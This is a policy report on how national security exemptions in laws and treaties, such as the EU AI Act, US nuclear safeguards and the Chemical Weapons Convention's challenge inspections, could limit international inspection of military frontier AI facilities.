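# National security exemptions and limits on inspection of military AI facilities

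## Arms control inspections and frontier AI facilities

An arms control inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a site where a state may hold something that an agreement bans or limits. Governments have accepted such visits for missiles, nuclear material and chemical plants. Since at least 2023, researchers have proposed similar checks for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies own most of the data centres where these models run, but armed forces and intelligence services use the models too, and states have long restricted what foreigners may see at military sites. Similar questions arose under older treaties, and any agreement on frontier AI would have to settle whether a state can keep inspectors out if it runs its frontier AI inside a defence or intelligence establishment.

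Military ownership alone has not kept inspectors out in the past. Under successive treaties, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile and bomber bases, which are among the most closely guarded places in either country. They had access because a treaty listed the bases and both governments kept honouring it. A government that wants to give less access can negotiate a national security exemption into the agreement, cover equipment during a visit, accept only a few visits a year, suspend visits altogether, or classify the work so that few people may lawfully discuss it with a foreigner. It also benefits when other states can demand an inspection but never do. Moving AI computers onto a military base would help a government with some of these more than with others.

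### What verification is for

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute and a London research centre, lists three aims: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting an honest state demonstrate that it complies. Even weak checks deter cheating somewhat, because a state that plans to cheat cannot know whether or when others will notice. The handbook's test is whether the system has a reasonable chance, though not a certainty, of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough for the other parties to act. The United States has applied much the same standard, according to Woolf's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a report for the US Congress on New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

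"Early enough" would be hard to define for AI. A country needs years to build a missile force, but a training run, which produces an AI model, takes weeks or months. The model is a file that its owner can copy.

In Woolf's account, verification starts with the treaty text, which defines what the parties may and may not do. Satellites and inspectors then collect data, analysts sort it, and political leaders judge whether it amounts to a violation and how to respond. The text also determines what inspectors look for. A complete ban is the easiest rule to check because a single banned item proves a breach, and UNIDIR and VERTIC count this among the reasons why negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles chose to ban them entirely. An agreement that capped the size of AI training runs would leave most AI chips in lawful use, so finding the chips would not prove a breach, and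 inspectors would have to learn what the chips were doing.

A state that demands intrusive inspections usually has to accept equally intrusive ones itself. Inspectors who come to a military base to count one weapon may see others. Woolf points out that verifying a treaty requires narrower information than an intelligence service would like to have, and a host government has good reason to suspect that inspectors want the rest. Some treaties therefore provide for managed access, which lets the inspected state shield unrelated secrets but still requires it to help resolve the concern about compliance.

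### Declarations, satellites and inspections

Verification usually begins with data declarations. Each state reports what it has and where, often when the treaty takes effect, and then updates the figures on a schedule or gives notice of particular activities. An AI declaration might list the location of every large data centre and the number and type of its chips. A state could cheat by leaving a site off the list, so the other parties need a way to look for omissions.

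A state can monitor compliance from outside using national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence collection. UNIDIR and VERTIC call the term a euphemism for every source a state has, and observe that negotiators have tended to avoid defining it. Governments would run these systems with or without a treaty, but a treaty can add a promise not to interfere with them. The Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* warned that the formal US–Russian prohibitions on interference would lapse when New START expired. Some agreements also let a state support an inspection request with its own intelligence, though this may reveal how capable its satellites are.

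Routine inspections take place at declared facilities, which are sites that a state has listed under an agreement and opened to regular visits. Inspectors compare what they find with what the state declared. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, international inspectors routinely visit weapons-related sites and chemical plants whose materials have both peaceful and prohibited uses, according to the American Chemical Society.

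A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection, requested by another party, of any site suspected of a violation, whether or not the site has been declared. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to request one, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes this right as a complement to the routine system. Challenge inspections would be the most important tool for inspecting a secret military AI site, because routine inspectors visit only declared sites.

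Inspectors may come from the other parties or from a standing organisation, and the Secure World Foundation (2024) counts these as separate practices. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) draws a related distinction that writers on AI often blur. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a state's civilian nuclear programme is in fact civilian, while inspectors under arms control treaties between rivals check military forces against agreed limits. The difference matters for military AI because the IAEA's task presupposes a civilian programme, whereas one AI model can serve a hospital and an air force at the same time. If an AI agreement copied the IAEA's role, a state that transferred its computers to the defence ministry could argue that they were no longer among the sites inspectors were meant to check. Under an agreement that followed the arms control pattern,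 the transfer would not give the state that argument.

### What a frontier AI facility contains

A frontier AI facility is a large data centre built around specialised chips. One chip has far too little capacity to train a leading model, so operators network tens or hundreds of thousands of them into a cluster that works on one job. Cables and switches carry intermediate results between the chips at every step of the calculation.

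Demand for power and cooling depends on the number of chips. Nvidia's DGX H100, a server that went on sale in 2022, holds eight chips and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need 12,500 servers and up to about 128 megawatts, not counting power for cooling. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which pumps, chillers or cooling towers must carry out of the building.

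To train a model, the cluster processes huge quantities of text, images and code and adjusts billions of numbers, the model weights, to improve the model's output. Compute is the processing capacity this takes, and developers count a run's total in operations (FLOP). The total is roughly the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed reached in practice, and the duration of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and reach 40 per cent of it would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, the compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

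Running a model, or inference, means computing an answer to a request while the weights stay fixed. One copy may need anything from a few chips to several dozen, and separate copies need not communicate. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model or serving it to millions of customers requires an industrial-scale facility, but a military agency that only wants a working copy can run it on a few racks in a guarded room.

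Training an AI model has become harder to tell apart from running it. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes, the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which closely resembles ordinary use.

### What shows from outside

A large AI data centre's building, substation, power lines and cooling equipment all show up in satellite images, and its waste heat may show in infrared. Chip purchases are another source of evidence, since one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board's estimate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are. This evidence exists whether the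 site is military or civilian, since fences and guards do not hide a hundred-megawatt power supply.

A state might use undeclared facilities, including small or disguised ones, to evade an agreement. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls such facilities "dark compute" and examines whether heat, sound or imagery would reveal an extreme example, chips on the sea floor. It remains unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site large enough to train a frontier model.

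An outside analyst can also run the arithmetic above in reverse. A site that draws 128 megawatts can hold only so many chips of a given type, which limits how many operations it can perform in 90 days. This upper limit is loose, because newer chips do more work per watt and a hall may be half empty. Even a good estimate would leave out most of what an agreement is likely to regulate. Satellites cannot show whether the chips form one cluster or many, whether they are training a model or running one, whose model it is, or where copies of the weights have gone.

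Servers look much the same whatever they are computing, so an inspector of an AI facility would need records or measurements as well as a tour. The UN Scientific Advisory Board believes that parties could verify the amount of compute, and how it is divided between training and running models, now or in the near future. It is much less hopeful about verifying the models themselves, many of whose properties even their developers cannot reliably verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as feasible today, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a more cautious judgement by Miles Brundage and colleagues that the most demanding level of audit, with short-notice visits and monitoring designed to catch active deception, is not yet feasible. Rival states would presumably want audits close to that level.

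The information that inspectors need may be sensitive. A facility's location and computing capacity, the most basic facts in any declaration, could reveal other strategic secrets, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects resistance to verification for this reason.

### Four kinds of military involvement

"Military AI" can describe very different arrangements, and they do not raise the same problem for an inspector.

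A military officer may use a commercial model over the internet, as any paying customer does. The model's weights stay in the company's data centre, which also serves other customers. Even if the officer's requests are secret, the data centre remains an ordinary commercial site, and having a military customer gives the state little ground for closing it to inspectors.

A developer may instead install a copy of its model on a classified network, a government network approved for secret information, as US companies have done for the Pentagon. Foreign inspectors would be unlikely to get access to it. But the developer trained the model somewhere else, usually in a commercial data centre, and the government may at most give its copy a little further training. Keeping inspectors out of the classified network would hide how the military uses the model, but would leave the original training run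 as open to inspection as before.

Classified work can also take place on a commercial campus. A US company site may hold a facility clearance, which is government approval to access classified information, while other halls on the same campus serve the public. Classified and commercial jobs might then share a power supply, a network and staff. An inspector would want to account for the whole cluster, but the government would want to protect the few rooms used for classified work, and could cite that work as a reason to keep a large amount of commercial computing closed to inspection.

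Finally, a defence or intelligence agency could train frontier models itself, with the chips, the training run and the weights all at one site it controls. A government AI project, a state-led programme that pools a country's frontier AI development under one authority, might take this form.

How much exclusion matters depends on what the agreement regulates. A limit on training would still be largely verifiable if inspectors could not see the officer's requests or the classified copy, but could become almost unverifiable if they were shut out of a state-run training site. A limit on how armed forces may use AI would be hard to verify in all four arrangements, because the evidence is in requests and logs that a military customer will guard wherever the chips are. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from deliberately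 pessimistic assumptions. It argues that states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years of serious effort, but that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. A military data centre presents the easier engineering problem, but its politics may be closer to those of weapons. Panda and McKeon report that politics has always been the main obstacle in nuclear verification.

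### No inspection treaty for AI

As of early December 2026, no treaty gives foreign or international inspectors access to AI data centres. As reported, none of the announcements governments made about AI during the autumn provides for such access. In September China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compliance would be difficult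 to check in any case, because satellites cannot observe a human decision inside a command post.

Other arrangements are voluntary or concern matters other than inspection. The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed in November, deals with secure supply chains and sets up working groups, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). A France-led declaration on AI safety commits its signatories to share information but is not binding, as Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports. The closest thing to an outside check is a domestic arrangement in which six US companies that signed an accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies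 choose the auditors, and other states gain no right to send inspectors.

A treaty does not look close either. VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Goldberg says in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, that negotiations on a binding treaty for autonomous weapons recently suffered a setback. Dwan, who helped negotiate an earlier UN agreement on digital technology, recalls that some governments suspected talk of AI safety was the start of another non-proliferation treaty, meant to keep the technology from them.

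No treaty has yet given inspectors the right to enter an AI data centre. Evidence on excluding military facilities from inspection therefore has to come from nuclear and chemical weapons agreements, and from AI proposals that no government has adopted.

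## Laws and treaties that exempt national security activities

A national security exemption removes military or intelligence activities from a rule, or lets a state refuse access on security grounds. These exemptions take several forms. An exclusion from scope puts an activity outside the agreement, so the state need not declare it and can keep inspectors away without breaching the agreement. A right of refusal lets a state keep inspectors out of a site that the agreement would otherwise open to them, but the state has to invoke it. A continuation clause lets a state carry on a particular military activity without inspection, usually on conditions such as reporting how much material it has set aside.

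### The EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI products sold or used in the Union, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as people sell them, put them into service or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, including private contractors and defence ministries. In July 2026 the European Union rewrote other paragraphs of Article 2 but kept this wording, which appears in Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope*, an unofficial copy of the current text.

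Recital 24, in the preamble to the text that the Council of the EU adopted, explains how the exclusion applies to systems with both military and civilian uses. For example, the Act does not apply when an army uses an AI system to search satellite images for vehicles. If a relief agency borrows the system to look for flood damage, even for a week, the Act applies to that use, and the agency must make sure the system complies. A company that sells one system to both armies and relief agencies must comply from the start, although the Act still does not cover its military customers' use of the system. The Act also does not cover an army's use of a system originally sold as a civilian product.

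The recital is loosely worded on this last case. It states that a civilian system used for military purposes "should not fall within the scope" of the Act, but omits the word "exclusively". A company would have a weak argument that a single military customer therefore exempts its whole product, because a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, and the words "in so far" in the article limit the exclusion to the military use.

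The exemption therefore depends on what a system is for. Moving a model's computers onto a military base would not exempt the model if it still served civilians. This would be hard to enforce. A regulator who suspected that a military data centre also did civilian work would need records from the defence ministry, which could reply that the Act gives the regulator no authority there.

European courts might narrow the exclusion. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis from the University of Amsterdam's information law institute (IViR) published in full on Verfassungsblog, describes the exclusion as contrary to earlier EU case law. In *Privacy International* (2020), for instance, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law covers a national measure requiring telecoms companies to hand data to security agencies, even for national security purposes. The analysis also notes that national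 security, which the Act excludes, is hard to distinguish from public security, which it covers. A system for tracking terrorist suspects could plausibly fall under either.

For frontier AI, another exclusion in Article 2 may matter more than the military one. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. An agency that trained a model only for its own experiments might never need the military exclusion. An international limit on training runs would have to cover this excluded stage.

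The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, exempts products made exclusively for defence and those "specifically designed to process classified information" (European Union, 2024). If an AI agreement borrowed the second exemption, a state could exempt a cluster by building it to handle classified work, regardless of what else the cluster computed.

### The Council of Europe convention and the UN panel

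The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, treats national security and defence differently in its convention on AI. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", with the understanding that these activities will still respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions. Under Article 3(4), national defence matters "do not fall within the scope of this Convention", and no such understanding is attached.

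Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption". The description fits the article's breadth. Its "related to" test is much looser than the EU's "exclusively", and an intelligence contract at a commercial data centre could meet it. A party may still choose to apply the convention to its security services, and its other human rights obligations continue whether or not it does.

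The European Commission (2025) attributes the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's founding treaty, its Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. The exclusion is therefore poor evidence that governments considered rules for military AI and decided against them. States negotiating an AI agreement outside the Council of Europe would not face this restriction.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. Governments tightened the exclusion of military AI as they negotiated the resolution. An earlier draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), described a resolution that "focuses on artificial intelligence in the non-military domain". Under the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the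 establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution and the activities of both bodies are "limited to the non‑military domain". Although this limit is in the preamble rather than the paragraphs that create the panel and the dialogue, it leaves panel members little room to assess military systems.

The UN General Assembly addresses military AI in a separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which does not cover civilian AI. A frontier model with both civilian and military users therefore falls only partly under each resolution. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act justifies excluding defence partly on the ground that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework", but the Council of Europe's treaty and the UN panel also exclude it.

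No treaty yet opens AI data centres to inspectors, so these exclusions have so far only kept national security activities out of rules and discussions. They matter for inspection mainly because negotiators may copy their wording.

### The American exclusion from nuclear inspections

International nuclear inspections already include a national security exclusion for the United States. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires all other members to accept IAEA safeguards (accounting and inspections) on their peaceful nuclear material. Industrial countries such as Germany and Japan worried that inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage, so President Johnson promised in 1967 to open American nuclear facilities to inspection too, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". An agreement along those lines took effect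 in 1980.

After the 1991 Gulf War revealed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA drew up a model Additional Protocol that requires states to declare more and lets inspectors visit more places, including undeclared ones. The United States signed its own version in 1998, with two provisions that states without nuclear weapons do not get. Article 1.b lets it exclude the protocol from applying wherever it would give inspectors access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or to places or information associated with them. Article 1.c lets it use managed access to protect the same things. Iran, which has refused inspectors access to military sites, has no equivalent of Article 1.b.

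The U.S. Code records that, under the exclusion, the United States will neither allow inspections of such locations nor declare information about them. The exclusion can therefore remove a site from the agreement's scope, and inspectors may never learn that the site exists. According to the State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), undeclared activities would include some at sites in the civil nuclear programme. A commercial campus with a few classified AI halls would be in much the same situation. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) reported that Washington had told the IAEA it would make "full and repeated use" of both provisions.

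Other states accepted this because the protocol was meant to find secret weapons programmes in countries that had promised not to have one. The United States had made no such promise, and the Senate committee observed that the IAEA had little to discover there. The United States requested every IAEA inspection on its territory from 1993 until at least the committee's report, and all of them covered material that the military no longer needed. The State Department claimed that the American signature helped persuade many other governments to accept the protocol. It had reason to stress this benefit because it was asking the Senate for approval, but 81 states had signed by March 2004.

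An AI agreement between the United States and China would be more like arms control between rivals, since each would want to check the other's most advanced laboratories and security agencies. If each could exclude activities of national security significance, the agreement would not cover many of the sites it was written for.

### The President's power to refuse a chemical inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds the United States in the same way as other members, but Congress added a right that the other members had not negotiated when it passed the implementing law in 1998. Under section 6727 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the President "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests.

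The power is broad because "any facility" includes private plants as well as military bases, it covers both routine and challenge inspections, and the threat need only be possible. The section's opening words, "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", might restrain a President who wanted to hide a violation, but the section does not require the President to publish reasons or offer inspectors another way to resolve their concern.

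The convention lets a host protect secrets through managed access, but gives it no general right to refuse an authorised challenge inspection. If the President refused one under section 6727, the refusal would be lawful under American law but would breach the treaty. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform a treaty. Without such a rule, any party could release itself from a treaty by passing a statute. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states without ratification.

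American courts would still follow the statute. When a treaty and a federal statute conflict, courts apply whichever came later, and Congress passed this law a year after the Senate approved the convention. This rule determines what American officials may do, but it does not change the United States' obligations to the convention's other members.

Under section 6727, a government thinking of challenging an American site has to allow for a presidential veto, and a government facing an American request can cite the veto when it argues for similar treatment. The same law bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad, which other governments could cite as a second precedent when they host inspections. It is hard to tell how far either provision has changed any government's conduct, because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The nuclear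 exclusion was better in one respect, because the IAEA and its members knew its terms before they agreed to them.

### Warrants and government-owned sites

Private owners have separate legal protection. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches, and an American official who escorts foreign inspectors into a factory is taking part in such a search. Under section 6725 of the US Code, the government must first ask the owner, operator, occupant or person in charge for consent. That person may refuse "for any reason or no reason", in which case the government needs a warrant from a judge.

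The warrant requirements depend on the type of inspection. For a routine visit, the government applies for an administrative warrant and must show, among other things, that the plant is legally required to report data, that it was selected according to the convention's procedures, and that the visit stays within annual limits. If the government's sworn statement covers these points, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant. It must show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a violation has occurred or is occurring, and must describe the place to be searched and the things to be searched or seized.

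Another state's suspicion may fall short of probable cause, and that state may not want to show an American judge the intelligence behind it. In *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, Hersey and Ventura (1998) predicted that the Justice Department would usually fail to meet constitutional standards for these searches. They were analysing a 1997 bill that would also have stopped courts from blocking inspections. The criminal warrant in the final law addresses part of their objection, but it makes a challenge inspection harder to carry out at an unwilling company. The convention allows a host to take account of its constitutional limits on searches when it gives access, but forbids it to use those limits to conceal a violation.

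Inspecting a government-owned site would probably require no warrant. The Fourth Amendment protects people and companies against the government, and a federal agency has no obvious right to protection from the rest of the federal government. Section 6725 leads to the same result, because it requires no warrant once the owner consents, and the executive branch can direct its own agencies to consent. The law plainly covers inspections at such sites, since another section deals with the credentials of contractors who accompany inspectors at "a United States Government facility".

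Mixed ownership complicates inspection. A company might own the chips in a data centre on leased military land, or run a cluster that the government owns. The company could then claim rights as owner or occupant, and employees might object to a search of their personal belongings. A complete government takeover of a private AI data centre would remove a legal obstacle to inspection, because the President could admit inspectors without going to a judge. The President could also turn them away, much as section 6727 allows for chemical inspections.

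### Submarine fuel and paragraph 14

The Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits member countries without nuclear weapons from building nuclear explosives, but it does not forbid them other military uses of nuclear material. The usual example is powering a submarine. The reactor's fuel may be uranium enriched highly enough for a weapon, and navies do not want inspectors examining the reactor. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, published in 1972, lets a state withdraw material from inspection for a "non-proscribed military activity".

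To suspend safeguards, the state first tells the IAEA about the activity. It must confirm that the material is not subject to a separate promise of peaceful use and that nobody will use it for nuclear explosives during the suspension. The state and the IAEA then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances of the suspension. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

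The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The IAEA can negotiate over timing and reporting but has no say in whether the country should build the submarine. By 2023 Brazil and Australia had opened talks with the IAEA about arrangements for naval fuel, but no country had completed one. The hard questions include which stages of making and storing the fuel count as military activity, and how to account for material that may stay in a reactor for decades.

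An AI agreement could include a similar clause. A state might withdraw a stated number of chips for military work, report how many it held and later return them to an inspected data centre. Inspectors can measure returned uranium and compare the amount with the records, but a returned chip carries no reliable trace of what it computed. The state could train a prohibited model on the chips during the withdrawal and keep the weights.

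### Who decides that national security is at stake

Lawyers call a clause self-judging if the state that invokes it also decides whether its conditions are met. The American nuclear exclusion is an example. Under the State Department's interpretation, the United States has "sole discretion" over its use, and the department or agency whose activities are affected makes the decision. The official who decides whether inspectors can see a secret programme may therefore work for the organisation that runs it.

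Section 6727 gives the decision to the President, and an American court would be unlikely to review it. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging federal decisions, does not cover the President's own actions. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security. Another member of the convention could still object internationally, because a President's finding under American law does not settle whether the United States has complied with the treaty.

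A self-judging clause does not always prevent international review. The main world trade agreement lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. When Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on goods in transit, a World Trade Organization panel decided in 2019 that it could check for itself whether such an emergency existed. It also expected Russia to identify its security interests in good faith. Russia won the case. The United States has maintained that panels have no authority to review such claims. The panel's reasoning would help an AI agreement only if the parties gave a court or panel jurisdiction over disputes.

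The other clauses differ in who decides what is exempt. Article 2(3) of the EU Act does not refer to what a government "considers" necessary, so the Court of Justice could in principle decide whether a system's purpose was exclusively military. Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe convention does not specify who judges what relates to national security, so in practice each party makes the first decision. Under Paragraph 14, the state chooses the military activity, but the IAEA must agree to the reporting terms.

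Even if a tribunal could review an exemption, it might take months to rule, and a training run could finish in that time. For a usable check, states would need either a faster procedure or a rule requiring any government that refuses inspection of a site on security grounds to address the compliance concern in some other way.

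## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a fast procedure for inspecting suspected sites, including military bases. As written, the procedure is close to what an AI agreement would need for inspecting a secret government data centre. But no member has used it, so nobody knows how well it would work against an unwilling host.

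### From the request to the report

Article IX of the convention lets each member request an inspection of "any facility or location" on another member's territory or under its control (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*). It makes no exception for military sites and obliges the host to permit the inspection. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* quotes a 2001 statement by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs the inspectors, that a challenge may concern any site, "military or civilian, open or sensitive". A government that turned inspectors away from an army base would breach the convention, even if its own law allowed the refusal, as American law does.

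A request for a challenge inspection goes to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, at the same time. It must name the country, the point of entry (usually an international airport), the size and type of the site, and the suspected violation. It must also include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion, but the convention sets no standard of proof. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop in Washington where 28 experts from eight countries worked through a hypothetical case. They thought a request could rest on evidence that was far from conclusive and need not reveal its sources.

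The requesting state can withhold the exact location at first, which preserves some surprise, but it must supply the location in time for the Director-General to tell the host at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. It may also propose an observer to accompany them. The host can refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal.

The Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. This requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state can vote, and because the threshold counts every member, absences and abstentions help the requesting state. If the Council fails to meet in time, the inspection goes ahead. A powerful ally of the accused state therefore cannot veto the inspection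 and would need 30 other members to vote with it.

Part X of the Verification Annex, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable from there. The outer limits for an undeclared site are as follows:

| Time, counted from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
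| Within 12 hours | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| Within 36 hours | The inspectors reach the perimeter |
| Within 108 hours | The host lets them inside |
| Up to 84 hours after entry | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

Most of the delay comes from arguments over the perimeter, the boundary of the area open to inspection. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the host's preferred boundary, that boundary becomes final. Those 72 hours plus the 36 for travel make up the 108-hour limit. The host can enlarge the requested area but not shrink it, because its alternative must contain the whole original area. Greengarden expected Syria to propose a narrower perimeter, which the text does not allow. A larger area can still benefit the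 host because it keeps inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait outside and leaves more places to hide things.

Once at the perimeter, inspectors log and photograph the traffic leaving the site. They can inspect outgoing vehicles, subject to managed access, and take air and soil samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside it. They may not search people or private cars. During one trial inspection at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at a change of shift, and the inspectors could concentrate only on tankers and trucks carrying drums. Before the inspectors arrive, the only record of departures may be the host's own, which, according to Tucker, the OPCW regarded as worthless.

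A host country can take up to five days to open an undeclared site after learning that inspectors want to see it. The US Department of Defense considered the full 108 hours allowed for access an absolute right, though others disputed this. Declared facilities must open sooner. Inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and at most types of declared site they can enter after a briefing of no more than three hours. The slowest timetable therefore applies to undeclared sites, which are the main reason for challenge inspections.

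In five days, a host probably could not remove thousands of servers from a large AI data centre unnoticed. But it could easily stop a training run, delete the logs and carry out a copy of the model on a portable drive, in a pocket or a private car that the inspectors could not search. Under an AI agreement with the same timetable, inspectors could still count chips, but they would need records that the host could not alter in the meantime to find out what the chips had been computing.

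Inspectors have 84 hours inside the site, including nights. Workshop participants heard that inspectors could realistically collect and analyse about five to seven samples in that time. Under managed access, the host state must still allow "the greatest degree of access", taking its constitution into account.

The inspectors send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office and a final one within 30 days of the end of the inspection. The final report, which goes to every member, covers what they found and how far the host cooperated. The Executive Council then considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the requesting state abused its right. If it finds abuse, it examines whether the requesting state should pay some of the cost of the inspection.

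### What members have used instead

By the time of the 2002 workshop, the convention had been in force for five years and no member had requested a challenge inspection. Greengarden was still calling for the "first ever" request after hundreds of chemical attacks had been reported in the Syrian war. No request appears to have followed. The OPCW continues to prepare for a challenge inspection, and its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) is one of the progress reports that members asked for in 2003.

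Some member states have accused others of violating the convention without requesting a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons, and Cuba accused the United States of breaking the convention at the US base at Guantánamo Bay.

The convention also allows members to consult each other before a challenge. A member that receives a request for clarification has ten days to answer, and the Executive Council can forward such requests and have experts examine the reply. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a member must exhaust these steps before requesting a challenge inspection. The European Union replied that Article IX encourages consultation "without prejudice" to the right of challenge, and that the negotiators deliberately replaced "shall" with "should, whenever possible". The EU's reading fits the text better. Workshop participants thought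 many governments would take a challenge without prior private talks as a "slap in the face", but that such talks would give a guilty state warning to clear the site.

In a technical assistance visit, a member invites OPCW experts to help it analyse a suspected attack. Britain did this after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, as did Germany in 2020 after the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The experts can confirm which chemical the attacker used, but they work for the country that invited them and get no access to the suspect's laboratories.

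In 2014, the Director-General set up a fact-finding mission to establish whether toxic chemicals had been used as weapons in Syria. It studied attack sites, samples and witness accounts. The International Peace Institute (2017) notes that the mission had no mandate to attribute responsibility, whereas an investigation under Article IX would examine whether a member state had used a chemical weapon. Article X of the convention also provides for investigating attacks, but only at the request of the state under attack, and the Syrian government was very unlikely to request an investigation of itself.

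In 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections twice a year at Barzah, a government research centre near Damascus. On 19 January 2017 the OPCW gave ten days' notice of the first visit. Syria postponed it, citing security. The inspectors arrived on 25 February, more than five weeks after the notice, whereas a challenge inspection would have allowed Syria five days.

In late 2026, governments were still choosing alternatives to challenge inspections. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain endorsed a Ukrainian national report on Russia's battlefield use of riot control agents, called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, and asked Sudan to complete an investigation of itself, none of which would put an inspector inside a suspected military site.

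### The debate over Syria in 2018

On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma, outside Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. They fired 76 missiles at one of them, Barzah, although OPCW inspectors who visited the previous November had found no scheduled chemicals (those on the convention's control lists) and no prohibited activity. Greengarden argues that governments sure enough of their intelligence to bomb Barzah could have requested a challenge inspection there instead. The case offers some test of the usual explanations for the lack of such requests.

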